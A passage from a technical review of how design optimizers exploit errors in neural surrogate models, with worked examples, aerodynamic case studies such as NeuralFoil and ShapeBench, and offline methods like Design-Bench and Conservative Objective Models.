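On the data range, the error is at most 0.1, and the surrogate explains 98% of the variance in true values if the data are evenly spread. The surrogate's slope is zero at $x=0$ and at $x=6.67$. Anywhere below 6.67, the slope points towards $x=0$, so gradient ascent from any training design converges to the true optimum. It comes within 0.01 of the optimum in 22 steps when it starts at $x=1$ with $\eta=0.1$.

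A population spread between −15 and 15 ends at the upper bound instead. Beyond $x=10$ the cubic term outweighs the squared term, so the prediction is higher than at the true optimum. Twenty candidates drawn uniformly at random from the whole range have a 97% chance of including at least one in that region. Selection keeps it, and its offspring spread towards still higher predictions until they reach $x=15$. The predicted value there is $-225 + 337.5 = 112.5$, but the true value is −225.

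**A narrow error.** The second surrogate adds a ripple:

$$\hat f(x) = -x^2 + 0.01\sin(100x), \qquad \hat f'(x) = -2x + \cos(100x).$$

The surrogate's error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1, and the true slope $-2x$ is smaller than that in magnitude wherever $|x|<0.5$. The two slopes can cancel there, which gives the surrogate 16 local peaks. Gradient ascent from $x=1$ with very small steps stops at the first peak it reaches, at $x=0.445$. The true value there is −0.198, so the regret is about twenty times the surrogate's largest error.

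The earlier bound on regret, which would be 0.02 here, doesn't apply because gradient ascent never reaches the true optimum. It stops well short of the surrogate's maximum at $x=0.015$, where a population search would end up with almost no regret.

| Error | Search | Final $x$ | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1x^3$ | Gradient ascent from 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $0.1x^3$ | Population, −15 to 15 | 15 | 112.5 | −225 |
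| $0.01\sin(100x)$ | Gradient ascent from 1 | 0.445 | −0.193 | −0.198 |
| $0.01\sin(100x)$ | Population, −15 to 15 | 0.015 | 0.010 | −0.0002 |

The results depend on the settings as much as on the algorithm. With the cubic error, gradient ascent from $x=7$ also climbs to the upper bound. Engineers often restart a gradient search from many random points and keep the design with the best prediction, so the search covers the design space much as a population does. Ten random starts between −15 and 15 would have a 96% chance of including one above 6.67, which would lead to $x=15$ and the best prediction. If the upper bound were 9 instead of 15, even an exhaustive search would return the true optimum.

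The ripples are 0.063 apart, and with $\eta=0.1$ a single step can be longer than that. Gradient ascent then jumps from one ripple to another and never settles on a peak.

### What repeated selection does to error

Selecting the designs with the best predicted performance favours those the surrogate overestimates. In an evolutionary search, the selected designs also produce the next set of candidates. The offspring of an overestimated design usually share its error, so they tend to be selected too, and within a few generations most of the population can descend from it.

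Evolutionary algorithms cope fairly well with random measurement noise, because a candidate that scored well by chance will probably score lower when the optimizer evaluates it again. A surrogate's error at a given design is the same every time, so evaluating the design again does not correct a score that is too high.

A population also responds to slopes averaged over the area it covers, and this is why narrow ripples hardly affect it. Suppose the candidates follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and a candidate's number of offspring rises linearly with its prediction. Selection then shifts the mean in proportion to

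$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(x, \hat f(x)\big) = s^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f'(x)\big].$$

Averaging multiplies the ripple's slope by $e^{-(100s)^2/2}$. With $s=0.05$, this makes the slope about 270,000 times smaller, so the local peaks no longer stop the population. For the cubic error, the average slope is $-2m + 0.3(m^2+s^2)$. If $s$ is greater than 3.33, this is positive for every $m$, so selection moves the population towards the upper bound even when it is centred on the true optimum. These thresholds are only rough guides, because most evolutionary algorithms select by rank, which gives extreme predictions less weight, and adjust their spread as they go.

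In particle swarm optimization, a related method, each candidate design, or particle, moves partly towards the best design that any particle has found so far. If the surrogate badly overestimates one design, that error can redirect the whole swarm. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) compared swarms that relied on a surrogate with swarms that ran the high-fidelity solver on every particle at every iteration. The surrogate-only swarm did significantly worse when the target was a band-stop response, which blocks one range of frequencies. It still found good designs for a band-pass response, which lets one range through, possibly because such designs were more common in the design space.

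### False optima in evolutionary computation

Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found that an evolution strategy converges to the wrong place if the approximate model has false optima. Jin defines false optima, which are the same as spurious optima, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (2005).

Jin and Sendhoff (2006), in *Approximate Fitness Functions*, a patent assigned to Honda's European research institute, describe experiments on two standard test functions. For the Ackley function, which has many small dips around one deep one, they trained a small network on 600 points left over from an earlier evolutionary run. Such points are unevenly spread, as is often the case with data engineers reuse from previous projects. The network with two input variables had a false minimum near (1, −4), and a new evolutionary search converged to it. For the Rosenbrock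 function, a network trained on 150 points had its global minimum where the true value was very large.

Adding 150 random points to each training set removed the false minima, and the searches then came close to the true ones. With 12 variables, Jin and Sendhoff added 450 random points to the existing 1,000. The networks fitted their training data well, but the searches still converged to the wrong place on both functions.

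In two dimensions, 150 points are enough to put about one in each square of a 12-by-12 grid. In 12 dimensions, a grid that fine has almost nine trillion cells. Even a grid that only divides each variable's range in half has 4,096 cells, nearly three times the number of training points. Jin considers a globally correct model very hard to build for this reason and recommends evolution control, which mixes true evaluations into the search.

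Surrogate error can also help an evolutionary search. Jin notes that a smooth surrogate can smooth out the small local optima of a rugged true objective, which makes the main optimum easier to find. However, smoothing generally also moves the main optimum.

### Why searches end at the bounds

In the cubic example, the search ended at a bound because the prediction was still rising there. Neural surrogates often behave the same way away from their data. Many use units that make the prediction piecewise linear, so it becomes exactly linear far enough out along any straight line. If the prediction is rising there, it keeps rising until the search reaches a limit the designer set.

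With several variables, a linear prediction is highest at a corner of the allowed box, where each variable is at its upper limit if its slope is positive and at its lower limit if its slope is negative. The formula for an adversarial image also gives this corner, with $\epsilon$ equal to half the allowed range. Fazliani and colleagues observed this in ShapeBench, where optimizers pushed variables to extremes at which the surrogates' predictions had low confidence.

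A wide initial sample helps evolutionary search reach regions of surrogate error early, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional box lies close to its edges. If 18 variables are drawn uniformly from their ranges, about 85% of the designs have at least one variable in the outermost 5% at either end of its range. Training data clustered around sensible designs will cover little of this region.

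A design at a bound may be a true optimum rather than a spurious one, as in the earlier case of an airfoil with no minimum thickness.

Gradient search can also move far from the surrogate's training data if the predicted score keeps rising. *Optimizing Sensor Placement for Hydrogen Leak Detection in Enclosed Infrastructure* (2026) used gradient search to place gas sensors, with bounds set by the building and a minimum spacing between sensors. The search climbed towards peaks in sparsely sampled parts of the input space, where the surrogate network systematically overestimated performance. In simulation, the chosen layout's true score was 0.11 below the prediction, which made the layout useless. The bounds kept the sensors inside the building but did not keep the layout close to those in the surrogate's training data.

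### Which errors each family finds

Gradient search is most vulnerable to errors that create steep slopes near its path. It can stop at a ripple in the surrogate that is too small for any accuracy test to detect. When a design has many variables, it also combines small errors far more efficiently than random variation does. It reaches a distant overestimated region only if the surrogate's predictions rise all the way there, or if the search starts close by.

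Population-based search is most vulnerable when the surrogate overestimates performance across a broad region, wherever that region lies within the bounds. It passes over small ripples in the surrogate, and it can cross a region of low predicted performance to reach one where predictions are high. But random mutations rarely align with the slope of the error, and this disadvantage grows with the number of variables.

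Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues fit this account. When they evolved images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel, with 784 numbers per image, the network's confidence reached 99.99% in fewer than 50 generations. For colour images, with 196,608 numbers per image, the median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 generations. The two experiments also used different networks and training sets, and Nguyen and colleagues had expected the much larger set of colour photographs to make the network harder to fool.

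They then had the search evolve a small program that drew each image in regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes, instead of setting each pixel separately. Median confidence rose to 88% after 5,000 generations, although people still couldn't recognize the images. An engineer's choice of shape parameters could have a similar effect, because a description with fewer, more coordinated variables makes the search more efficient, including at finding surrogate error.

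### Manifold drift

Bounds on individual variables don't guarantee a realistic design when realism depends on how the variables fit together. For example, each number in a description of a car may be within its normal range even though together they describe a car with no wheels.

This problem is most severe in the latent spaces of generative models. A generative shape model learns to turn a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a three-dimensional shape. Hunyuan3D, a large model of this kind, represents each shape with 4,096 vectors of 64 numbers each, or 262,144 numbers in total. Realistic shapes occupy only a thin surface in that space, called a manifold, and almost every other combination of numbers gives a nonsensical shape.

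Seiler, Talabot and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization*, call the movement of a design away from this surface manifold drift. In their notation, $z$ is the latent vector, $\mathcal D$ is the decoder that turns it into a shape, and $\mathcal O$ is an objective to minimize, such as drag:

$$z^{(k+1)} = z^{(k)} - \eta\,\nabla_z\,\mathcal O\big(\mathcal D(z^{(k)})\big).$$

The formula contains only the objective. It has no term that penalizes a step for leaving the surface or makes later steps return to it, so departures can accumulate.

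The training data also contain no information about which directions away from the surface improve a design. Suppose every known design has $x_2 = 0$. A surrogate of the form $g(x_1) + a x_2$ then fits these designs equally well for any value of $a$. If $a$ is a weight in a linear model trained by gradient descent, it keeps its random initial value because its input is always zero. Gradient ascent on the design with step size $\eta$ still adds $\eta a$ to $x_2$ at every step. With $a=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$, a hundred steps move $x_2$ from 0 to 5 and raise the prediction by 2.5, though no data support this increase.

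Something similar may happen in real networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that their classifiers' slopes differed markedly in size between training images and test images. They suggest that away from the training set, networks may revert to slopes like those they had before training.

Seiler and colleagues tested drift by reducing the volume of chairs by 70% with two shape models. They measured how far the optimized chairs differed in appearance from real ones, so lower scores are better. Plain gradient descent scored 47 with the older model, which describes a chair with 256 numbers, and 88 with the newer one, which uses 2,048. The newer model is more expressive, and the best method tested on it scored 32, so plain gradient descent did worse in a space that contained better chairs. The models also differ in ways other than size.

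They calculated the chairs' volume directly from the shape, without a surrogate. Drift can happen even when the objective is accurate, because a chair that has partly disappeared does have less volume and no requirement rules it out. A surrogate adds another source of error, because its predictions become unreliable for degenerate shapes and can be far too favorable. Seiler and colleagues minimized the drag of cars with a surrogate trained on 836 simulated cars. The methods they compared with their own produced over-smoothed bodies, surface artifacts and disappearing wheels.

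Wu, Maruyama and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generative Inverse Design*, argue that such failures occur because a surrogate predicts how a design will perform but does not measure how likely the design is under the training data. Their diffusion-based method adds such a measure to the objective. Seiler and colleagues' flow correction instead periodically moves the design back towards realistic shapes.

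Drift doesn't always produce a defect as visible as a missing wheel. In the inductor designs of *HFORD*, a search that leaves the range of responses the model has learned can still produce a smooth, plausible frequency curve that no physical device could have. In that case, the predicted and simulated curves had similar shapes, but the simulated peak was shifted far enough to miss the target.

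## Evidence from aerodynamic shape optimization

Aerodynamics offers direct evidence about spurious optima because engineers can often run a trusted flow solver on an optimized shape and compare the result with the surrogate's prediction. Much of this evidence involves NeuralFoil, a surrogate that Sharpe and Hansman trained to reproduce the flow solver XFoil. They used the 56% of about 7.9 million XFoil runs that converged. NeuralFoil's drag predictions are off by 2.0% on average on held-out cases, but that average is a poor guide to its accuracy on optimized designs. In some problems, XFoil's results for airfoils optimized with NeuralFoil match the predictions almost exactly, but in one, the optimizer found a shape that XFoil could hardly analyse.

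### A glider wing with and without a validity constraint

*Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) optimized the wing of a small unpowered glider together with its flight controls. For each candidate wing, NeuralFoil predicts lift, drag and pitching moment, and a trajectory optimizer uses those predictions to find the best way to fly the glider. A gradient step then adjusts the 18 numbers that describe the wing's cross-section, and the cycle repeats.

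In the landing task, the glider has to touch down gently in the shortest distance. It starts at 6 metres per second from heights of 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and the optimizer minimizes the average objective value over the four flights. The task favours a thick, strongly curved wing that acts as an air brake during a steep descent.

NeuralFoil returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 with every prediction, learned from whether XFoil converged on its training cases. Affinita and colleagues use this score as a validity signal and constrain it to be at least 0.6 at every operating point near the flight path. An operating point combines an angle of attack with a Reynolds number, which reflects the wing's speed and size. They ran the landing task with and without this constraint.

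Without the constraint, the predicted landing cost was 160, 17% lower than the 192 reached with it, but the mean confidence fell almost to zero. The wing section thickened to 33% of its chord (the distance from its front edge to its back edge), and its upper surface crossed its lower one. XFoil failed to converge at 92% of the operating points near the flight path, and NeuralFoil's median error at the remaining points was 13%. With the constraint, the mean confidence stayed at 0.97 and the median error was 3.5%.

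The lower predicted cost would not by itself show that the optimizer exploited surrogate error, because removing a constraint can never worsen the best available prediction. XFoil's failures are stronger evidence, but they mean only that the team could not verify the design, not that it performs worse. Nobody knows the wing's true landing cost, so its regret cannot be calculated. The 13% error probably understates the surrogate's overall error, since it covers only the 8% of points that XFoil could solve, and those are likely to be the easier ones.

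The low confidence and the failed XFoil runs are also nearly the same piece of evidence, because the confidence score estimates whether XFoil will converge. A score near zero therefore correctly predicted that the runs would fail.

The wing is invalid whatever its aerodynamics, because its surfaces cross. Sharpe and Hansman point out that both NeuralFoil and XFoil can analyse a self-intersecting airfoil, so even converged results for every case would not have made this one valid. The problem also required the section to be at least 5% of the chord thick everywhere, which should have prevented a crossing. But the optimizer enforces its constraints through penalties, so a final design can still violate them.

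The wings that Affinita and colleagues designed with the constraint still performed well when every final flight was recalculated with XFoil's values in place of NeuralFoil's. The landing wings from three starting airfoils had an average cost of 184 in XFoil, close to the 192 that NeuralFoil predicted in the comparison above. In a second task, which rewards distance, the glider flew 60 metres on average, up from 24 metres with the starting airfoils. Affinita and colleagues report the comparison without the constraint only for landing, so we don't know how often the other tasks would go wrong without it.

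### Two airfoil problems with very different gaps

Fazliani and colleagues also used NeuralFoil, for two airfoil problems in ShapeBench, and ran the best designs through XFoil:

| | Single-point problem | Multi-point problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Highest lift-to-drag ratio | Lowest weighted average drag |
| Flight conditions | One, at a 5° angle of attack | Six lift coefficients from 0.8 to 1.6 |
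| Reynolds number | 10 million | About 440,000 to 625,000 |
| Gap between NeuralFoil and XFoil | About 9% on the best designs, up to about 18% on others explored | Within 0.5% for four optimizers, at most 2.67% for the fifth |

In the single-point problem, four optimizers produced airfoils with predicted ratios between 255 and 364. Gradient-based refinement then brought all four to about 360 and made their shapes almost indistinguishable. XFoil gave about 327 for each. Because the four airfoils are practically the same design, they provide only one measurement of surrogate error, and the agreement between optimizers does not show whether the prediction is right.

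A ratio is more sensitive to error than drag alone. If the surrogate's relative errors in lift and drag are $\epsilon_L$ and $\epsilon_D$, the predicted ratio divided by the true one is

$$\frac{1+\epsilon_L}{1+\epsilon_D} \approx 1 + \epsilon_L - \epsilon_D.$$

A search for the highest lift-to-drag ratio favours airfoils whose lift the surrogate overestimates and whose drag it underestimates. If each error is 2%, the predicted ratio is 4.1% too high.

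An error of one drag count also changes the lift-to-drag ratio more as the optimizer reduces drag. An airfoil with a lift coefficient of 1.8 and a predicted drag of 50 counts has a predicted ratio of 360. If its true drag is 55 counts, its true ratio is 327, so an error of 5 counts could account for the whole gap in ShapeBench. On an airfoil with 200 counts of drag, the same error would change the ratio by only about 2.5%.

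The multi-point problem avoids most of this. It fixes the lift at six values, so the objective contains only drag. It also takes a weighted average of the drag at these six conditions, so an airfoil benefits fully from surrogate error only if the surrogate underestimates its drag at all six. If the six errors were independent and equally large, the average would have a typical error 42% as large as each of them. Averaging would not reduce errors that the six conditions share.

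Still, the 9% gap may not come mainly from the ratio. The two problems also differ in Reynolds number by a factor of about 20, and Fazliani and colleagues note that the single-point optimum lies near the edge of NeuralFoil's high-confidence region. The single-point problem required a confidence above 0.90, a stricter limit than the glider's, yet the optimizer still found a design within that limit that NeuralFoil substantially overestimated.

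The search did worse when it ignored the requirements, converging to thin, highly curved airfoils with predicted ratios between 400 and 700 and a confidence near zero. Fazliani and colleagues call these shapes aerodynamically meaningless. Some of the increase may be real, however, because the search also ignored the limits on thickness and pitching moment, and a thinner airfoil with no moment limit can have a higher true ratio.

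### The Daedalus airfoil

The multi-point problem comes from the *Daedalus*, a human-powered aircraft built at MIT. Mark Drela designed its central wing section, the DAE-11, and later formulated the design as an optimization problem. The airfoil needs room for two spars, a trailing edge that can be built, and a limited pitching moment.

Sharpe and Hansman used this problem to test whether an optimizer would exploit NeuralFoil's errors. Starting from a symmetric airfoil, a gradient-based optimizer found a solution in about seven seconds on a laptop. They then used XFoil to compare this solution with Drela's original airfoil and one they had optimized with XFoil itself. All three had similar shapes and drag.

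This comparison measures regret more closely than the ShapeBench check. Fazliani and colleagues measured how far the prediction for the selected airfoil was from its XFoil value, while Sharpe and Hansman also tested whether a search using XFoil directly would have found a better airfoil. However, Sharpe and Hansman report that gradient-based optimizers stop early when run directly on XFoil, because its results change slope abruptly. If their own XFoil search stopped short of the best airfoil, the true regret is larger than the comparison suggests.

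The airfoils optimized with XFoil and with NeuralFoil both have a lower surface that curves slightly inward near the front, where the DAE-11 is flatter. This is a fault because *Daedalus* was covered in thin plastic film shrunk over its ribs, and the film would lift away from a hollow and form a bubble. Drela knew this, but the optimization problem did not include it. A better surrogate would not have removed the hollow, since the search with XFoil produced it too.

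Drela's 1998 chapter, *Pros & Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, describes another fault that can occur without a surrogate. At low speeds, smooth flow often leaves the surface of a wing, turns turbulent and reattaches further back, enclosing a pocket of slow air called a laminar separation bubble. As Sharpe and Hansman summarize it, optimizers tend to fill in the place where the bubble would form. The drag does fall at the chosen flight condition, but the altered shape performs much worse at other conditions.

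In that case, the objective is too narrow. Designers respond by optimizing over several flight conditions, as in the *Daedalus* problem, and Sharpe and Hansman suggest also varying the assumed turbulence of the air. Multi-point objectives can both make it harder for an airfoil to benefit from surrogate error at a single condition and keep it from performing well only there.

XFoil's predictions are approximations too, and a 0.5% gap between NeuralFoil and XFoil doesn't include XFoil's own error. XFoil models a thin layer of air next to the surface and treats the flow outside it as frictionless. Sharpe and Hansman cite a comparison in which XFoil was more accurate than full CFD for high-lift airfoils at low Reynolds numbers, so it is a reasonable reference for *Daedalus*. The glider is a harder case because the wing model has to cover angles of attack up to 23°, where the flow can separate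 and XFoil is least dependable. XFoil can also give two answers for the same airfoil and angle, depending on whether the previous calculation was at a higher or lower angle. Real flows sometimes behave this way too, but it means the reference value may not be unique.

### A car with no solver to check it

ShapeBench also includes a passenger car, its hardest case to interpret. The optimizer adjusts twenty parameters that stretch, tilt and scale the body of an estate car to minimize its drag coefficient. The surrogate is a neural network trained on 1,200 simulated cars, with an average error of 2.6% for this body style. Fazliani and colleagues ran four optimizers, and all of them converged to about the same shape, with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.065, whereas production cars rarely get below 0.2.

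The optimized car looks wrong, with a rear that droops until there is almost no clearance above the road. Thirteen of the 20 parameters ended at their limits with every optimizer. ShapeBench's diagnostic tool, which combines fixed checks with a language model's assessment, rated the risk of surrogate exploitation as high and the design's physical credibility as low.

Fazliani and colleagues could not run a flow simulation to check the new car's predicted drag coefficient of 0.065, because the dataset's creators had computed their 12,000 simulations under a restricted software licence and distributed only the results. The diagnostic tool cannot replace a simulation, since it examines only the shape and the surrogate's output. Its check on the drag coefficient accepted anything between 0 and 1.5, so 0.065 passed. The warnings came from the geometry, including the number of parameters near their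 limits, and from the language model's interpretation of the numbers and the flow images.

Surrogate error is a plausible explanation, because the optimized car is unlike almost any car in the training data. If the training cars were spread evenly over the permitted ranges, only one in 8,192 would have all 13 of the extreme parameters in the same half of their ranges as the optimized car. The 1,200 training cars therefore probably included none in that region, let alone near the corner where the optimized car lies.

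But Fazliani and colleagues also propose a minimum ground clearance for the rear, and they describe the low-clearance shapes as "aerodynamically favorable but physically implausible". If such shapes do have low drag, the surrogate's prediction for the drooping car may be correct, and the fault may be a missing constraint. The available evidence does not distinguish this explanation from surrogate error, and both may be true.

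The problem's definition of the drag coefficient probably contributes too. A drag coefficient is the drag force divided by the air's dynamic pressure and a reference area, which ShapeBench fixes at 2.37 square metres. The optimized car is the smallest permitted, at 80% of the original in every dimension. This reduces its frontal area by 36%, so the coefficient should fall by about as much even if the car keeps its shape. Dividing by the smaller area gives a coefficient of about 0.10, which is still very low, so the fixed area explains only part of the result.

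Fazliani and colleagues repeated the search with two sets of tighter limits, and even more parameters ended at their bounds. They take this as a sign that the surrogate has no credible optimum inside the permitted range. But an accurate surrogate could produce the same pattern. Over a small enough range, any smooth function that slopes at the starting design is nearly linear, so its optimum is at a corner.

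### An aircraft with less drag than theory allows

Classical theory can take the place of a simulation for another ShapeBench aircraft, a blended wing body, whose fuselage merges smoothly into its wings. Fazliani and colleagues searched for the shape with the lowest total drag, using a surrogate trained on 8,830 simulations of 999 shapes. The optimizers all converged to a stubby aircraft with an aspect ratio (span squared divided by wing area) of about 1.0. Its predicted drag coefficient was 0.003 to 0.004, compared with about 0.027 for a reference design.

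A wing that produces lift also produces drag, because air spills around its tips and leaves a swirling wake. For a flat wing with lift coefficient $C_L$ and aspect ratio $A$, this induced drag is at least

$$C_{D,i} = \frac{C_L^2}{\pi A}.$$

The aircraft had to reach lift coefficients of about 0.206, which at an aspect ratio of 1.02 gives an induced drag coefficient of at least 0.013. The surrogate predicted less than a third of that for the total drag. It also predicted that the aircraft would reach this lift at an angle of attack of 4.9°, compared with 9.0° for the reference design, although short wings normally need steeper angles. The surrogate is clearly wrong here, and no missing requirement could explain its prediction.

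Fazliani and colleagues then required an aspect ratio of at least 2.5. The predicted drag roughly doubled, to between 0.006 and 0.007. But the minimum induced drag at that aspect ratio is 0.0054, which leaves at most 0.0016 for skin friction and all other drag, an amount they consider unphysical for any real aircraft. The optimizer had moved to a different corner of the design space, where once again at least four parameters were at their limits and the predicted drag was too low.

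A minimum ground clearance would remove the car's drooping rear, but if the surrogate is also inaccurate for other shapes, the optimizers may find one of those with an unrealistic prediction.

### Optimized shapes that matched their solvers

In *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators*, Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the whole flow around an airfoil and calculated lift and drag from its predictions. A gradient-based optimizer moved ten control points to reduce drag while holding lift constant, with limits on the shape to prevent degenerate results such as an infinitely thin wing. They scored the final designs with the original solver and compared them with a design from DAFoam, a specialized program that computes exact gradients from the flow equations.

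The DAFoam airfoil had 190.2 counts of drag. The airfoils designed with a single network averaged 191.9 counts across ten starting shapes and had slightly rounder fronts. Allen and colleagues then trained five networks on different parts of the data and averaged their slopes at every step, which reduced the drag to 189.8 counts. That is 0.4 counts below the DAFoam design, but the difference is too small to show that the airfoil is better, because the optimizer was also balancing drag against the other requirements.

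Averaging helps because the networks share the slope of the true objective, while the slopes of their errors partly differ and so partly cancel. Errors that all five networks share would remain. In a regression over ensemble sizes, each additional network reduced the true drag by about half a count.

Shukla, Oommen and colleagues (2023) worked on a much easier problem in *Deep Neural Operators Can Serve as Accurate Surrogates for Shape Optimization*. They varied only the amount of camber (the curvature of the airfoil's centre line) and the position of its maximum, and trained their networks on 40 simulated airfoils. The simulated air moved at half the speed of sound, but the Reynolds number was only 500, at which viscosity dominates and the flow stays steady. The surrogate's lift-to-drag ratio had a single smooth peak within the permitted range, and all 15 runs of the optimizer, each with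 a different random seed, found it.

This optimum lies on the edge of the range that the training data cover, with the camber as far forward as the problem allows. The prediction seems sound here, although such an optimum would be a worrying sign in the car problem. Shukla and colleagues simulated the flow around the optimized airfoil with the solver that had produced their training data, and the streamlines agreed well, including the circulation near the trailing edge. Close to the surface, however, some of the predicted streamlines started from the airfoil itself, as if air were flowing out of it. The best airfoil may well lie outside the range, but that would be a limit of the search and would not make this optimum spurious.

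*Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) covers three shape problems in two and three dimensions, including two with flow around an object. Surrogates trained on both values and slopes led to more accurate optimal shapes than surrogates trained on the same number of examples without slopes. This result fits the earlier argument that an optimizer's final position depends on the slope of the surrogate's error.

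### What separates the successes from the failures

The cases differ in the number of variables, the amount of training data and the way engineers could check the result:

| Problem | Shape variables | Training data | Outcome for the final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil, Shukla and colleagues | 2 | 40 simulated airfoils | Flow largely agrees with the solver |
| Blended wing body | 9 | 8,830 simulations of 999 shapes | Predicted drag below the theoretical minimum |
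| Airfoil, Allen and colleagues | 10 | Random variations of an airfoil | True drag within 1% of the DAFoam design |
| *Daedalus* airfoil | 18 | 7.9 million XFoil runs, 56% converged | Predicted drag within 0.5% of XFoil for four of five optimizers |
| Glider without validity constraint | 18 | As for *Daedalus* | XFoil failed at 92% of operating points |
| Passenger car | 20 | 1,200 simulated cars | No solver available |

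The number of variables does not predict how accurate the surrogate will be at the optimum. The blended wing body has half as many variables as the *Daedalus* airfoil, but its prediction was far worse. Allen and colleagues also optimized landscapes that steer water into pools, with 625 separate heights, and the results worked in the original simulator. In another task, they trained their network on scenes with at most four straight segments, and optimizing with it still produced successful curved scoops with many joints. They suspect that the network had learned local rules for how water meets a surface, which still apply when the overall shape is new. Steering water probably also tolerates larger errors than minimizing airfoil drag, because Allen and colleagues note that small errors in pressure can cause large errors in drag.

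Data coverage explains more. NeuralFoil was trained on thousands of times as many examples as the car surrogate, and the two-variable airfoil needed only 40 examples because its design space was so small. But a large dataset was not enough for the glider, because without the validity constraint the search left the region the data covered.

Ordinary engineering constraints help keep the optimizer away from designs where the surrogate is unreliable, even when they were imposed for other reasons. The spars of *Daedalus* need a certain thickness, which also excludes many of the thin airfoils on which NeuralFoil is unreliable. In the two-variable problem, the parameterization has a similar effect because every choice of the two variables gives a conventional airfoil. The car problem limited each parameter only separately, so extreme values were allowed in any combination.

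The evidence that a multi-point objective helps is weaker. NeuralFoil's predictions were much closer to XFoil's in the multi-point problem than in the single-point one, but the two problems also differed in other ways. The blended wing body was optimized over five flight conditions, and its surrogate's predictions still failed badly. The surrogate underestimated drag at all five, and averaging does not remove an error that every condition shares.

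Few of these comparisons change one thing at a time. Affinita and colleagues varied only the validity constraint, Allen and colleagues only the number of networks, and the 2026 work on slopes only the training method. The other conclusions come from comparisons across different shapes, surrogates and solvers. The people who report a success have also often built the surrogate themselves. NeuralFoil is the main exception, because Fazliani and colleagues and Affinita and colleagues tested it independently. Both obtained some optimized airfoils whose performance was confirmed in XFoil and some untrustworthy predictions.

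## Optimizing from a fixed dataset, and surrogates trained to be pessimistic

Surrogate errors are hardest to handle in offline optimization, also called offline model-based optimization, because no true evaluation can correct the surrogate during the search. The aim is still to find a design better than any in the fixed dataset.

An optimizer that can call the simulator can benefit from optimism. If the surrogate overestimates an unfamiliar design, the optimizer tries that design, and the poor result corrects the surrogate. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Design-Bench*, a collection of offline design problems, that optimism loses this benefit offline. The error stays in the surrogate and keeps steering the search toward that design. Staying very close to the known designs avoids most such errors, but it also rules out most improvements, because the best designs usually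 lie at the edge of the data or beyond it.

An optimizer can find a better design than any in the dataset because the data can contain the parts of that design without containing the whole. Suppose the true objective is $-x^2-y^2$ and the known designs include (0, 3) and (2, 0), which are worth −9 and −4. If a surrogate learns the separate effects of $x$ and $y$, the optimizer can use it to combine the best $x$ with the best $y$ and find (0, 0), which is worth 0. Trabucco and colleagues suggest that many real objectives split up in a similar way. A protein's fluorescence, for example, depends largely on groups of neighbouring amino acids.

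### Design-Bench

Design-Bench has eight tasks. In seven of them, the optimization method sees only the worse part of a larger dataset, so that better designs certainly exist:

| Task | Goal | Designs the method sees | Best of these (score) | Final scores come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 8-letter DNA sequence that binds strongly to a protein | Worst 50% | 0.439 | Measurements |
| TF Bind 10 | The same with 10 letters | Worst 50% | 0.467 | Measurements |
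| NAS | Accurate image-recognition network | Worst 70% | 0.436 | Training the network |
| ChEMBL | Molecule with a high value in a laboratory test | Worst 50% | 0.605 | Learned model |
| Superconductor | Material that superconducts at high temperature | Worst 80% | 0.400 | Learned model |
| Ant | Body of a fast four-legged robot | Worst 60% | 0.565 | Simulation |
| D'Kitty | Body of a four-legged robot that walks to a target | Worst 60% | 0.884 | Simulation |
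| Hopper | 5,126 weights of a hopping robot's controller | All | 1.0 | Simulation |

The score places a design's true value $y$ on a scale set by the full dataset, including the withheld part:

$$\text{score} = \frac{y - y_{\min}}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}.$$

A score of 1 therefore matches the score of the best design in the full dataset, and higher scores are possible. Each method returns 128 designs, and the main result is the best true score among them, averaged over eight runs.

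This is a lenient measure, since picking the best of 128 designs takes 128 true evaluations. It suits a laboratory that can test a batch, but not an engineer who can build only one prototype. It also favors methods that scatter their designs widely. On Ant, the evolutionary optimizer CMA-ES reached an average best score of 1.214, the highest of any method, but the median score of its 128 designs was −0.045, below that of the worst robot in the full dataset.

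### Plain gradient ascent

As a baseline, Trabucco and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary neural surrogate and ran 200 steps of gradient ascent from the 128 best visible designs. On some tasks, the best resulting design scored well above anything in the visible data, reaching 0.977 on TF Bind 8 and 0.518 on Superconductor. On Ant, it scored only 0.293. The starting designs included one that scored 0.565, so the method would have done better by returning them unchanged.

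In the robot tasks, slightly changing the angle of one leg can make a D'Kitty robot that otherwise walks well perform badly. A surrogate that varies smoothly between known designs can easily miss such a drop in performance.

The number of search steps matters as much as the task. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tracked the true score after every step on two tasks. With an ordinary surrogate, the search found good designs if they chose the number of steps by hand, but the true score soon fell if the search continued. The same thing happened in the earlier two-variable example. Design-Bench fixes the number of steps and leaves a better rule for choosing it to future work.

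### Conservative Objective Models

Trabucco and colleagues (2021) train the surrogate to predict low values in the places where gradient ascent would otherwise go. Their method, Conservative Objective Models (COMs), works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of designs from the dataset.
2. From each one, take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. The end points are designs that a search on this surrogate would be likely to return.
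3. Update the network to fit the known values, lower its predictions at the end points and raise its predictions on the known designs.
4. Repeat with new end points, since each update changes where gradient ascent leads.
5. After training, take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the finished surrogate, starting from the best known designs, and return the final designs.

Step 3 minimizes the loss

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big]}_{\text{fit to the data}} + \alpha\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat f(x)\big]}_{\text{end points}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)\big]}_{\text{known designs}}\Big),$$

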